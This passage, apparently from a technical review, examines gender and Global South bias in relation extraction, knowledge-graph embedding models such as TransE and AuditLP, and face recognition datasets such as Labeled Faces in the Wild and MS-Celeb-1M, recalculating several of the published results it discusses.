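recall gap = (share of women's true facts found) − (share of men's true facts found)

The same formula applies to the Global South and the Global North. A negative recall gap means the model misses a larger share of the relations about the under-represented group.

Suppose a test set contains 200 true facts about women and 800 about men. The model finds 150 of the facts about women and 640 of those about men. It also extracts 10 false facts about women and 90 about men.

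- The recall gap is 150/200 − 640/800 = 0.75 − 0.80 = −0.05, or five percentage points against women.
- The false positive balance is 10% − 20% = −10 points by the definition in the text. By the caption's definition, it is 10% − 150/790 = −9 points.

Stranisci and colleagues treat a negative balance as bias against the group, because they take it to mean that the model tends to overlook the group's members. But a negative balance for women could also mean that the model extracts fewer false facts about them. In this example, 6% of what the model extracted about women is false, compared with 12% for men. The recall gap is easier to interpret, because missing a true fact is always a failure.

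### What the trained model missed

The recall gaps only partly match the associations in the training data. On SREDFM, the model found a smaller share of women's facts than men's for positions held (a gap of −0.17) and memberships (−0.12), but a larger share for relationships (+0.07). One would expect these gaps if the model had learned to associate men with jobs and women with families.

The NYT results don't fit that explanation. Women in NYT have far more relationship facts per person than men (0.211 versus 0.078), yet the model found a smaller share of women's facts than of men's, with a gap of −0.17. The total number of facts may explain this better. Women are such a small minority in NYT that, even at those rates, they would have only about 36% of all the relationship facts.

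The largest gap by origin was for works in CrossRE, where the model did much worse on people from the Global South (−0.30). On SREDFM, it did better on this group for places (+0.23) and languages (+0.29). It did slightly worse on their fields of work (−0.03), although the training data showed no significant difference there.

Some of these gaps could be due to chance, because Stranisci and colleagues calculated a gap for any relation with at least ten facts in the test data. If a relation had ten facts and only two were about women, missing one of those two would lower women's recall by 50 percentage points.

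### The balancing experiment

Models trained on small datasets benefit from pre-training, in which a model learns from a larger dataset before the target one. Pre-training on SREDFM raised ReLiK's F1 on CrossRE from 44.7 to 52.0, while its F1 on NYT fell from 89.3 to 88.5.

Stranisci and colleagues then tried to balance the pre-training data by gender. They kept every SREDFM triple that involved a woman and added triples about men until the numbers were equal. This left 836,638 examples, 50.7% of which involved at least one woman. The table shows the false positive balance in percentage points:

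| How the model learned | Women, CrossRE | Women, NYT | Global South, CrossRE | Global South, NYT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target dataset only | −2.2 | +5.6 | −8.3 | −2.1 |
| SREDFM first | −5.8 | +0.6 | −6.7 | −1.6 |
| Gender-balanced SREDFM first | −4.4 | 0.0 | −9.9 | −5.9 |

The text of the paper twice gives the +0.6 as +0.06, probably a slip.

Balancing the pre-training data improved women's score on CrossRE from −5.8 to −4.4, but the score was still worse than with no pre-training. For people from the Global South, balancing worsened the score from −6.7 to −9.9 on CrossRE and from −1.6 to −5.9 on NYT. Stranisci and colleagues report smaller declines for this group, from −8.3 and −2.1 respectively, because they compare the balanced model with one that had no pre-training. Comparing it with the unbalanced pre-trained model, as done here for both groups, is better because only the pre-training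 data differ.

Stranisci and colleagues point out that balancing SREDFM by gender reduced the Global South's share of the dataset from 18.9% to 16.9%. This fall implies that the women in the dataset are less likely than the men to come from the South, so replacing men with women also replaced some Southerners with Northerners. If the shares among people and among triples are similar, about 14% of the women and 20% of the men were born in the South. In the *Times* records that Layegh and colleagues examined, women similarly account for 13% of the records about people from Western countries but less than 3% of those about people from the Middle East.

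That explanation is incomplete. On SREDFM's own test data, the Global South's score improved after balancing, from −1.7 to −0.3, despite the same fall in its share. The balanced dataset was also about a third the size of the original, so the model saw roughly 70% fewer examples about Southerners, a much larger drop than the fall in their share. Pre-training on an unbalanced random third of SREDFM would have shown how much of the change came from size alone.

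The shift from −1.6 to −5.9 on NYT could also be due to chance. With an F1 near 89 on about 2,300 test facts, the model probably extracted only a few hundred false ones, so the shift may amount to 10 or 20 facts. And since the measure counts errors, the lower score might partly reflect fewer false claims about people from the South. The experiment shows that balancing a dataset by gender can change its geographic mix, but it is much weaker evidence that such balancing makes a model worse for people from poorer countries.

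After balancing, the model's F1 was 52.1 on CrossRE and 89.8 on NYT, slightly above the unbalanced pre-trained model on both target datasets. On SREDFM itself, F1 fell from 71.1 to 64.8.

### Accuracy by gender and region

Layegh and colleagues looked at gender and region together. They sorted the people in the *Times* data into ten groups, trained a model called REBEL, and calculated its F1 for each group:

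| Region | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| European or Western | 0.805 | 0.795 |
| Middle Eastern | 0.890 | 0.870 |
| Asian | 0.902 | 0.773 |
| Latino or Caribbean | 0.911 | 0.889 |
| African | 0.756 | 0.000 |

Groups with more training data did not consistently get better results. Western men made up 61.7% of the records, but the model did better on Latino men, who made up 4.6%. Women scored within about two points of men in three regions, but Asian women scored 13 points lower than Asian men. African women made up only 0.3% of the records, so their score of zero is probably based on only a handful of test sentences.

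Layegh and colleagues filled the gaps by having GPT-4 write new sentences about real people from the under-represented groups, using facts from Wikidata and Wikipedia. They report that this reduced the disparity score, here the average difference in F1 between any two groups, from 0.226 to 0.080. The reduction comes entirely from African women, whose F1 rose from 0 to 1. When the score is recalculated for only the other nine groups, it rises from 0.071 to 0.078.

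Scores rose for several groups, including African men (from 0.756 to 0.923), but fell to 0.755 for Western men, so the differences between groups remained about as large as before. Duplicating existing sentences about the rarer groups was worse, cutting the overall F1 from 0.782 to 0.642.

### Measuring skew with a skewed knowledge base

All these studies of the *Times* data, and most of the comparisons by origin, use Wikidata to identify the people it covers poorly. Stranisci and colleagues acknowledge that some of the biases they found may reflect Wikidata more than the models.

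The problem is least serious for SREDFM's make-up, because the dataset was built by matching to Wikidata, so everyone in it should have an entry. But many entries don't give a birthplace. Of the 69% of people whose birthplace is known, 18.9% are from the Global South. The true share is 13% if everyone else was born in the North and 44% if they were all born in the South. For NYT, the range is 11% to 22%. Even 44% is far below the South's share of the world's population, so missing birthplaces can't fully explain the under-representation. They do make it uncertain which dataset is the most skewed.

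The measurements of the model's errors are more vulnerable to mistakes and gaps in linking people to Wikidata. When a dataset did not already link a person to Wikidata, Stranisci and colleagues used entity-linking software, which tends to confuse obscure people with famous namesakes. If the software links a little-known Ghanaian politician to an American with the same name, the model's errors about the Ghanaian count as errors about someone from the Global North. If a person has no Wikidata entry, the model can miss every fact about them without affecting either group's score.

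Inferring gender from first names would avoid the need for an entry, but leaving some people unclassified can also distort the results. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) tested ten name classifiers, three of them large language models, on Chinese names, American voters and political scientists. It points out that a classifier can achieve high accuracy by labeling only easy names. If the names it skips belong disproportionately to one group, the estimate of that group's share will be wrong even if every label is correct.

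*Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) offers an extreme example of missing gender data. It examined GPTKB, a knowledge base built by prompting a language model for facts. Among the entries classed as "person" that include a gender, there are 131 women for every 100 men, far more than in Wikidata. But only about 22% of the entries for people include one. If that rate applies to the "person" class, women could make up from 12% to 90% of it. The audit suggests that the model outputs gender mainly when it seems relevant. If it does so more often for women, the apparent female majority may not exist.

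The groups are also coarse. Under Stranisci and colleagues' definition, Rudyard Kipling, who was born in Bombay to British parents, counts as a Southerner, while anyone born in Chile counts as a Northerner because the country's development score is above 0.8. Taken literally, the definition leaves China out of the South because it was never colonised as a whole. But the 85% of the world's population that they assign to the South must include China, which has about 17%. If they counted Chinese people as Northerners in their datasets, their ratios for the South are too low. Layegh and colleagues infer ancestry from citizenship, so an American born to Nigerian parents would presumably count as Western.

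### Language models as extractors

Researchers increasingly use large language models for relation extraction, and these models don't need a mined training set for the task. That removes one source of skew, but the models have weaknesses that could affect some groups more than others. There is little direct evidence on whether they do.

Language models can be too cautious when extracting relations. Aguda, Wilson and colleagues, in *Conservative Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models often answer "no relation" when none of the relations on offer fits. This avoids false labels but loses information, so it matters which relations are listed. A list drawn from what Freebase recorded about company founders and officeholders would probably suit the chair of an American bank better than the leader of a market traders' association in Accra.

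Complicated sentences are another difficulty. In *LLMs Underperform Graph-Based Parsers on Supervised Relation Extraction for Complex Graphs*, Gajo, Rosati and colleagues compared four language models with a much smaller specialised program on six datasets. The language models did worse than the program when a text contained a complex set of relations. News reports often mention several people, offices and places in one sentence, so specialised models like ReLiK may remain useful for extracting relations from news.

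Language models also miss facts that a text only implies. In *Explicit vs. Implicit Biographies*, Stramiglio, Schimmenti and colleagues (2025) took 10,000 random people from Wikidata and had GPT-4o write two descriptions of each. One stated a chosen fact outright, such as that a man was a television actor, and the other implied it by mentioning his work in television productions. When asked for the fact, a language model gave no answer for 14.6% of the implicit descriptions and 1.3% of the explicit ones. The researchers then trained small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and found that training on implicit examples improved the results. Larger models may have less trouble with implied facts.

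A model that treats women and men identically could still produce a gender gap if newspapers introduce men by their job titles but more often leave readers to infer what women do. The model would then find fewer of the women's occupations. Stramiglio and colleagues used invented descriptions, so their results can't show whether newspapers do this. Finding out would require comparing how real articles describe women and men with the same jobs.

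## Predicting missing facts about people in knowledge bases

Relation extraction can fill a gap in a knowledge base only if some text states the missing fact. Link prediction estimates the missing fact from those already recorded, which is attractive because the gaps are large. Radstok, Chekol and Schäfer (2021), in *Are knowledge graph embedding models biased*, cite a finding that over 70% of the people in Freebase had no recorded birthplace and over 75% had no recorded nationality.

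Link prediction models learn to associate some occupations with men and others with women. In a test on people from 21 countries and regions, three of four methods recovered men's occupations more often than women's, by one to nine percentage points. Most of the skew seems to come from the data, and the evidence that models add to it is mixed. Removing gender information reduced accuracy only slightly in the reported tests, but it is hard to confirm that none of that information remains. There is no direct evidence yet that skewed predictions are added back to knowledge bases and used to train later models.

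### How TransE works

Most link prediction methods learn an embedding for each entity and relation, often a list of 100 or 200 numbers. TransE, one of the simplest methods, treats these numbers as coordinates and a relation as a movement from one point to another:

score(subject, relation, object) = −‖subject + relation − object‖

The double bars mean length. To score (Marie Curie, occupation, physicist), the software starts at Curie's point, makes the movement for "occupation", and measures the remaining distance to the point for physicist. The score is the negative of that distance, so 0 is an exact match and lower scores are worse.

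The points start in random positions. A knowledge base contains only facts that its editors believe, so the software makes false triples by swapping in random entities, such as (Marie Curie, occupation, footballer). It then moves the points to reduce a loss:

loss = max(0, margin + distance for the true triple − distance for the false triple)

If the margin is 1 and the true triple misses by 0.5, a false triple that misses by 2 gives a loss of 0, and the points stay where they are. A false triple that misses by only 1.1 gives a loss of 0.4, so the software moves the points so that physicist is closer to where Curie's movement ends and footballer is further away. As with the "no relation" examples in relation extraction, a random swap can produce a fact that is true but unrecorded, which the model then learns to reject.

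To guess a missing occupation, the software scores every occupation for that person and ranks them.

TransE handles people with several occupations poorly. *Bias in Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Bourli, 2021) gives the example of Leonardo da Vinci, who was a painter and an engineer. TransE has to place both occupations near the same point, which makes them look more alike than they are. A later method, TransH, reduces the problem by projecting entities onto a different plane for each relation.

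### How a gender statement can change a prediction

With only two numbers per embedding, the calculation fits on graph paper. Suppose that training has produced these invented values:

| Entity or relation | Embedding |
|---|---|
| Occupation (a movement) | (3, 0) |
| Gender (a movement) | (−1, 0) |
| Engineer | (4, 3) |
| Nurse | (4, 1) |
| Male | (0, 3) |
| Female | (0, 1) |

An invented person, Ama Mensah, has an entry that lists her university and employer but not her occupation or gender. The model uses those facts to place her at (1, 2.2). Adding the occupation movement gives (4, 2.2), which is 0.8 from engineer and 1.2 from nurse, so the model predicts she is an engineer.

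An editor now adds that she is female, and the software trains the model again. Her point plus the gender movement is (0, 2.2), which is too far from female, so training moves her point down, say to (1, 1.6). Adding the occupation movement now gives (4, 1.6), which is 1.4 from engineer and 0.6 from nurse. The model therefore predicts that she is a nurse, although her university and employer have not changed.

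No statement in the training data says that engineers are men, but if most of the engineers in it are men, their gender statements pull their points towards a height of 3. The engineer point then has to be at about the same height to fit their occupation statements.

Deleting Mensah's gender statement might not remove this influence, because a given name, a husband or membership of a women's football team can also place a person near other women in the embedding. Arduini, Noci and colleagues (2020) found in *Adversarial Learning for Debiasing Knowledge Graph Embeddings* that a person's gender can be predicted from the embedding.

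### Nudging people towards one gender

Fisher, Palfrey and colleagues at Amazon published the first study of social bias in these embeddings, *Measuring social bias in knowledge graph embeddings* (2019). They first compared the occupation scores of Barack and Michelle Obama. "Military commander" was among the 20 most female occupations, although Wikidata had 1,077 male commanders and no female ones, and "ballet dancer" was among the 20 most male. When they repeated the comparison with Donald and Melania Trump, only three of the 20 most male occupations and one of the 20 most female were the same. An individual's embedding depends too much on the particular facts in that person's entry.

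They therefore rejected comparisons between people and changed one person's embedding at a time:

1. Take a person's trained embedding.
2. Move it slightly in the direction that raises the score for "male" and lowers the score for "female".
3. Record how much the score for each occupation changes.
4. Repeat for everyone in the knowledge base and average the changes.

If the score for banker rises, the model treats being male as evidence of being a banker. The same procedure works for other pairs of values, such as two nationalities or two religions.

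In Wikidata, the occupations that rose most for men included baritone, military commander, banker and engineer. Those that rose most for women included nun, soprano, homekeeper and nurse. Some of these occupations are gendered by definition. Banker is not, but Wikidata had 6,664 male bankers and 280 female ones.

The scores broadly followed the headcounts, with exceptions. Women were 4.0% of the bankers and only 1.2% of the priests, but banker scored as more male (0.121 against 0.089). Fisher and colleagues could not identify the cause, because each embedding depends on many connected facts.

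For TransE, the averaging in step 4 turns out to be unnecessary. Fisher and colleagues scored triples with a dot product, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results, in place of the distance used above. The nudge adds 0.01 × (male − female) to the person's embedding, so the score for banker changes by

0.01 × (male − female) · banker

The change does not depend on the person's own embedding, so it is the same for everyone. The measure therefore describes the occupation's position relative to male and female, not how often the model makes wrong predictions about real women.

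### Two apparent mismatches

An appendix table in the 2019 paper has its column headings swapped, which makes the measure appear to fail badly. The table covers the 20 most female occupations in part of Freebase, but it lists 20 female nurses and 185 male ones, and 32 female fashion models and 508 male ones. The main text gives the same figures for the same dataset with the sexes reversed. With the headings corrected, women outnumber men in all 20 occupations.

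Two other appendix tables look swapped. One lists no Jewish rabbis and 32 African American ones, and the other lists five British barristers and 260 American ones.

Differences in group size explain a second mismatch. The Wikidata model associated "publisher" with Jewish people more than with African Americans, although the data had 16 Jewish publishers and 18 African American ones. Fisher and colleagues took this as a sign that their measure could find biases that counting would miss. But Wikidata recorded 1,588 people as Jewish and 16,280 as African American, so about 1.0% of the Jewish people and 0.1% of the African Americans were publishers. Comparing these rates would easily have revealed the association. The same is true of 19 of the 20 occupations that the model associated most with Jewish people. The exception, restaurateur, included only one Jewish person.

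### Does the model exaggerate the data?

Styliani Bourli and Evaggelia Pitoura proposed a simpler measure in 2020, which Bourli developed further in a master's thesis. It subtracts the embedding for male from the embedding for female to get a gender direction, then projects an occupation's embedding onto that direction to measure how much gender information it contains. With dot-product TransE, this ranks occupations the same way as the nudge, apart from the choice of sign. The two measures can differ when TransE is scored by distance, as Bourli did.

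Bourli also tested whether the model exaggerates the skew in its data. If 80% of the people with an occupation are women, one would expect eight women among the ten people whom the model considers most likely to have it. Bourli made this comparison for the five most male and five most female occupations in a large sample of Wikidata, counting an occupation as female if a larger share of women than of men held it. Men can still outnumber women in such an occupation, because the sample had five times as many men. A positive number means that the model chose more men than expected for male occupations, or more women than expected for female ones:

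| People chosen per occupation | TransE, male occupations | TransE, female occupations | TransH, male occupations | TransH, female occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +2.0 points | +16.0 | −6.0 | +8.0 |
| 20 | +4.0 | +7.0 | −2.0 | +6.0 |
| 50 | +4.4 | +0.4 | −0.4 | +4.8 |
| 100 | +3.6 | +0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |

The largest figure, 16 points, amounts to eight people out of 50, and it almost disappears with longer lists. For male occupations, TransH's lists mostly contained slightly fewer men than expected. This is weak evidence of exaggeration, and it depends on the method and the length of the list.

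Bourli's experiments with artificial knowledge bases suggest that a shortage of women in the whole knowledge base can also skew predictions, even for occupations that women are more likely than men to hold. Each knowledge base had 100,000 people and 200 occupations, which were divided into male and female ones. When 70% of the people were men, the model chose more men than expected even for many of the female occupations. Bourli gives the overall shortage of women as the reason why, in two of the five female occupations from Wikidata, men were the majority and the model chose even more of them than expected.

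In *The Lifecycle of "Facts"*, a survey of research on bias in knowledge bases, Kraft and Usbeck (2022) credit only Bourli and Pitoura with comparing a model's bias with the frequencies in its data. Radstok and colleagues had made a similar comparison in 2021 and got a different result.

### Changing the data

Radstok and colleagues argue that the data cause the bias, so researchers should correct the data and leave the models alone. To test this, they took a small subset of Wikidata with 4,905 men and 717 women and added women from the full database until the two sexes were closer to equal in the five most common occupations. They trained TransE and another method, DistMult, on both versions, and asked for the 100 people most likely to have each occupation. The table shows the percentage who were women:

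| Occupation | Original data | TransE | DistMult | After adding women | TransE | DistMult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician | 13.4 | 20.0 | 17.0 | 33.9 | 47.0 | 49.0 |
| Writer | 24.8 | 25.3 | 28.0 | 34.7 | 74.7 | 61.0 |
| Actor | 57.1 | 61.6 | 50.0 | 56.7 | 66.7 | 63.0 |
| Football player | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 49.5 | 91.9 | 50.0 |
| Physicist | 1.8 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 26.5 | 44.0 | 58.0 |

With the original data, the predictions stayed close to the actual shares. When the data changed, the predictions moved in the same direction, which supports the claim that the data matter most, but they often moved too far. For example, women made up just under half of the football players in the new data but 91.9% of TransE's predictions.

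Radstok and colleagues suggest that greater variance explains the overshoot. Random selection cannot explain the football result, because a random 100 players from the new data would include between about 40 and 60 women 95% of the time. The way the researchers chose the additional women might explain it. They picked women whose entries used the same properties and values as the existing data, so the model may have treated these women as unusually typical players. Training the models several times, or adding women at random, would help separate these possibilities.

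In a second dataset, from DBpedia, the error for athletes was in the opposite direction. Women made up 57.1% of athletes after balancing, but 45.0% of the athletes predicted by TransE and 22.0% of those predicted by DistMult. Balancing the number of men and women in a dataset therefore does not guarantee that a model will predict them in equal numbers.

The team first tried a standard balancing technique that creates new examples by averaging existing ones. It did not work, probably because averaging women's embeddings placed the new examples among the original ones, making that part of the embedding space even more female.

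### AuditLP: hiding people's occupations

These tests show whom a model associates with an occupation. They do not show whether it recovers true facts about women as often as true facts about men. Das, Soni and colleagues (2025), in *Social Biases in Knowledge Representations of Wikidata separates Global North from Global South*, addressed that question with a framework called AuditLP. They used 20 countries and "Arabia", which combines the countries of the Arabian Peninsula:

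- Asia and the Middle East: Arabia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey
- Africa: Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa
- Europe: France, Germany, Russia, Spain and the United Kingdom
- The Americas: Argentina, Brazil, Canada, Mexico and the United States
- Oceania: Australia and New Zealand

For each of these 21 geographies, they followed the same steps:

1. Collect everyone in Wikidata with that citizenship, along with the facts in their entries.
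2. Keep the occupations held by at least two men and two women.
3. Hide the occupation statement for half of the people with each occupation, keeping the ratio of men to women the same.
4. Train embeddings on the remaining facts.
5. Train a classifier, a small neural network, to decide from the embeddings whether a person has a given occupation. Half of its examples are people whose occupation was hidden, and half are people without that occupation.
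6. Compare the results for women and men on examples kept out of the classifier's training.

They repeated this with four embedding methods. TransE and DistMult are older and simpler. CompGCN is a graph neural network, which combines information from an entity's neighbours, and GeKC is a more recent generative method. The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of people with an occupation whom the classifier correctly identifies, and the recall gap is the difference between women's and men's rates. The false positive rate is the share of people without the occupation to whom the classifier assigns it.

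| Method | True positive rate, men | True positive rate, women | Recall gap | False positive rate, men | False positive rate, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.90 | 0.86 | −0.04 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| DistMult | 0.84 | 0.83 | −0.01 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| CompGCN | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| GeKC | 0.90 | 0.81 | −0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

These figures are averages over occupations and geographies. GeKC had the lowest rate of false predictions but the largest gap against women, so a model can be better overall and still have a larger gender gap. CompGCN had no gap, which suggests that the same data doesn't always produce one.

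The paper gives standard deviations of about 0.09 for the true positive rates of TransE and GeKC, but no significance tests. If the standard deviations describe variation between the 21 geographies, chance is unlikely to explain GeKC's gap but might explain TransE's. Comparing women and men within each occupation would give a more precise answer.

Das, Soni and colleagues also compared people aged 19 to 45 with people aged 60 to 90. Three of the methods predicted the younger group's occupations better, by two to four points, while CompGCN predicted them one point worse.

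### Do the results divide North from South?

Das, Soni and colleagues labelled each occupation in each geography as male-biased, female-biased or neutral, based on the difference between the two rates. For each geography, they counted how many occupations met each of five conditions, then used software to group geographies with similar counts. They report that, for all four methods, the groups broadly match the Global North and Global South, which they define as economically developed and developing countries.

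Thirteen of the 21 geographies do stay on the same side throughout. Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States are always in a northern group, and Arabia, Egypt, India, Nigeria, South Africa and Turkey are always in a southern one. The other eight change sides:

| Country | TransE | DistMult | CompGCN | GeKC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | North | North | South | North |
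| Brazil | South | North | North | South |
| Israel | North | North | South | North |
| Mexico | North | North | South | South |
| New Zealand | North | North | South | South |
| Russia | North | North | North | South |
| South Korea | North | North | South | South |
| Spain | North | North | North | South |

For TransE and DistMult, the software produced three groups, and the table follows the paper in treating two as northern. Under DistMult, one of those two consists of Argentina, Brazil, Israel, Mexico, New Zealand and South Korea, so the "North" depends partly on how the groups were labelled.

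The amount of data may explain much of the pattern. The five numbers are counts, so they will usually be larger for a country with more occupations in Wikidata, whatever the balance between women and men. *Diversity matters* (Das, Guda and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, gives the number of occupations for 12 of the 21 geographies. The United States had 1,886, France 1,272, Brazil 527, India 430, Argentina 420, South Africa 290 and Arabia 200. Under CompGCN, the eight geographies with the most occupations, down to Brazil, are all in the North, and the other four, from India down, are all in the South.

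Data volume does not fully explain the grouping, since TransE puts Argentina in the North and Brazil in the South, although Brazil had more occupations. It is also unclear from the paper whether its grouping method accounts for the size of the counts. Dividing each count by the country's number of occupations would settle whether that size affects the grouping.

Das, Soni and colleagues support their interpretation with economic data. Under TransE, for example, average GDP per person was about $44,800 in the main northern group and $11,800 in the southern one. But rich countries also tend to have more people and occupations in Wikidata, so grouping countries by data volume would show the same difference.

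The paper also lists occupations with opposite biases in the two regions, and suggests that women do more physical jobs in the North and more "soft" ones in the South. For TransE, though, businessperson, physician and photographer appear both in the list of occupations that are male-biased in the North and female-biased in the South and in the list with the reverse pattern. The biases evidently vary between countries within each region. The labels also describe which group's occupations the classifier recovers more often, and don't directly measure who does the work.

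The choice of embedding method also affects the results of the 2023 study. Das, Guda and colleagues used the nudging measure to list the 20 most male and 20 most female occupations in 13 geographies, once with TransE and once with ComplEx. For the United States and the United Kingdom, the two methods' lists had no occupations in common. The paper describes the overlap in Kenya as relatively high, at 0.70 for male lists of 80 occupations, where 1 would mean identical lists. But Kenya had only 100 occupations, and two random lists of 80 would score about 0.67. A finding that a particular occupation is among the most gendered therefore needs checking with a second method.

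### Removing gender information

Bourli and Pitoura's correction works on embeddings that someone has already trained. It subtracts the part of each occupation's embedding that lies along the gender direction:

corrected occupation = occupation − λ × (its projection onto the gender direction)

Setting λ to 1 removes the whole projection, and 0.5 removes half. In the two-dimensional example, the full correction would move engineer and nurse to the same height, so Mensah's gender statement would no longer favour either. It would also put them at the same point, because that example has no other information to separate them. Real embeddings have about 100 dimensions, so the correction removes much less of their information.

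Bourli measured the loss of accuracy by the share of test cases in which the right answer was among the model's top ten. For the 40 most gendered occupations in Wikidata, this share fell from 0.76 to 0.74 with λ at 0.5 and to 0.71 with λ at 1. With TransH, it fell from 0.79 to 0.77. The loss is probably smaller for other occupations, which contain less gender information.

After full correction, the projection measure always shows no bias, because the correction removes exactly what the measure detects. A better test is whether other uses of the embeddings become more even. Using data from Freebase, Bourli clustered occupations and checked the clusters for concentrations by religion, nationality and ethnicity. With λ at 0.8, the clusters were more balanced, but many were still uneven. Information about a group can remain in other dimensions, through facts such as a person's name or sports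 league.

Another approach is to train embeddings to be neutral by default, as Fisher, Mittal and colleagues (2020) did in *Debiasing knowledge graph embeddings*, a follow-up to the 2019 study. As Radstok and colleagues describe it, a second model predicts the sensitive attribute from each embedding, and training penalises the embedding if the prediction is correct. Earlier methods had made training at least eight times as long and reduced accuracy substantially. The new method added little training time, and its predictions were almost as accurate as those of an ordinary model. Radstok and colleagues object that such embeddings are neutral only with respect to the second model used in training, and a stronger model might still recover a person's gender.

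The 2020 method also lets users restore gender information for chosen relations, which is useful when gender is relevant. For example, a model that predicted the Catholic priesthood equally often for women and men would produce false facts. The case for ignoring gender is stronger for bankers, although doing so can still reduce accuracy if most bankers in the knowledge base are men. Fisher and colleagues declined to give a fixed list of occupations that should be gender-neutral, because the choice depends on the application.

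Newer work addresses gender information that reaches a model through a chain of facts. A player's entry might name a club, and the club's entry might name a women's league. Graph neural networks combine information along such chains. *Mitigating Relational Bias on Knowledge Graphs* (2022) found that one such network, RGCN, absorbed more bias than DistMult, which does not combine information along chains. The published version, *Fair-RGNN* (2025), reports that its method reduced the bias on three datasets while keeping predictions accurate. The 2022 version measured the reduction by comparing how often the model predicts an outcome for each group and how often it finds the true cases in each group.

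However, not all graph neural networks perform worse for women. CompGCN is one, and it was the only method in AuditLP without a recall gap.

### Can predictions feed back into the data?

If someone adds predicted facts to a knowledge base, later models may train on them as though people had recorded them. Suppose the occupations of 1,000 female and 1,000 male engineers are missing, and software fills them in at GeKC's average rates. It would fill in the occupations of 810 women and 900 men, leaving 190 women and 100 men without a recorded occupation. The women's entries would be almost twice as likely to remain incomplete.

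Skew could also enter through fact-checking. Fisher and colleagues point out that a knowledge base might use embeddings to judge new facts before accepting them. A true statement that a woman is a politician would then be more likely to fail the check than the same statement about a man. They do not report an actual case of this.

None of these studies traces a predicted fact into a knowledge base and then into another model. The nearest evidence concerns facts that software extracted from text. On 27 June 2018, a Wikidata user ran a script that copied information from Wikipedia and wrongly recorded the death of the comics writer Stan Lee. In early July, Google's and Apple's assistants told users that Lee had died. Radstok and colleagues consider Wikidata the likely source, although neither company confirmed it. They blame the same script for a Google result that listed Omar Khadr, a former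 Guantánamo Bay detainee, among Canadian soldiers. That error returned twice after it was first corrected, until Google intervened manually.

These cases show that an automated error can spread from Wikidata to products with very large audiences. They do not show a feedback loop, because neither error came from link prediction and there is no sign that a model trained on them. Other Wikidata users corrected Lee's entry quickly, although the script's changes led to an edit war and a temporary lock on the page.

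Accuracy is another obstacle to adding predictions to a knowledge base automatically. AuditLP tested its classifier on equal numbers of people with and without each occupation, but most occupations are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 people are engineers. A classifier with a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.07 would correctly identify 90 of them and wrongly label 693 other people as engineers, so only 11% of its positive predictions would be right. An operator would have to accept only the highest-scoring predictions or have people check the predictions.

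A fact predicted from an embedding does not come with the sources that Wikidata's editors ask for. A company with a private knowledge base can set its own rules, and outsiders would struggle to find out which of its facts began as predictions.

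## Face recognition datasets built from news photographs and celebrity lists

Labeled Faces in the Wild, a widely used face recognition dataset, came from captioned news photographs, and about three-quarters of its images show men. MS-Celeb-1M, also widely used, took its list of people from the knowledge base Freebase, ranked by how often the web mentions each person. Its demographic make-up is poorly documented, and researchers kept using it after Microsoft withdrew it in 2019.

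Skewed training data causes unequal accuracy. Software trained on few images of women tends to mistake women for men, and software trained without images of an ethnic group is worse at telling members of that group apart. Balancing the data removes most of the gap in gender classification but has mixed results for identity matching. Current systems still mistake one person for another far more often in some groups than in others.

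### Labeled Faces in the Wild

Newspapers usually name the people in a photograph in its caption, so software can take the label for a face from the caption, without a knowledge base. *Names and Faces in the News* describes how this worked on about half a million captioned news images:

1. A program found the faces, 44,773 in all.
2. A second program extracted the names from each caption and attached them to the faces as candidates.
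3. A third program grouped faces that looked alike and used the groups to choose between the candidates.

When a photograph shows two men and the caption names George W. Bush and Tony Blair, the caption alone may not show which is which. But if one face resembles the faces in 50 other photographs whose captions all mention Bush, it is probably his. This clue is available only for people who were photographed repeatedly.

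Huang, Mattar and colleagues report in *Labeled Faces in the Wild* that the method labelled about 77% of the faces correctly. Their cleaned version appeared in 2007 with 13,233 images of 5,749 people. Cleaning corrected names but could not add people missing from the news coverage. A few errors remained, some caused by name order. Wang Nan also appears as Nan Wang, and Wang Yingfan as Yingfan Wang, so the dataset counts these two people as four.

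In the dataset, 71% of people have only one image, but five have more than 80 each. Bush has the most, and the other four are Blair, Colin Powell, Donald Rumsfeld and Gerhard Schröder. Together, the five account for 1,140 images, or 8.6% of the total.

The usual estimate, that the dataset is 77.5% male and 83.5% white, comes from a 2014 technical report by Hu Han and Anil Jain at Michigan State University. *Heterogeneous Face Attribute Estimation* (Han, Jain and colleagues, 2017) lists that report as an early version of the work. The figures appear to be shares of images. If so, the five politicians explain little of the gender skew, because 75.4% of the remaining images would still show men. Women's 22.5% is close to their share of people in print and broadcast news at the time (17% in 1995 and 24% in 2010), so most of the skew probably came from the news itself.

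Huang and colleagues acknowledged from the start that the images in *Labeled Faces in the Wild* had "biases", but their examples were photographic, such as the lack of poor lighting and side views. They later warned more broadly on its website that the dataset has very few children, no babies, very few people over 80 and a relatively small proportion of women, and that many ethnicities have "very minor representation or none at all". They also warn that the dataset is too small for firm conclusions about subgroups, and that they did not intend it for vetting commercial products.

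High scores on the dataset can hide serious failures. The standard test has 6,000 pairs of images, half showing the same person and half two different people. In *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026) trained several models that score about 99.7% on it, which is about 18 errors. If a group appeared in only 36 of the pairs, a model could get half of those wrong and still score 99.7% by getting all the others right. Most of the mismatched pairs are also easy, because the people in them were paired at random and often differ in sex, age or ethnicity.

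### MS-Celeb-1M and ranking by fame

In *MS-Celeb-1M*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2016) set out to build software that could recognise a million celebrities and link each face to the right Freebase entry, for example to Anne Hathaway the actress rather than Shakespeare's wife of the same name. They took real people from Freebase, left out anyone whose appearance is unknown, and ranked the rest by the number of web documents that mention them. They kept the top million names and collected about 10 million images of the top 100,000 people.

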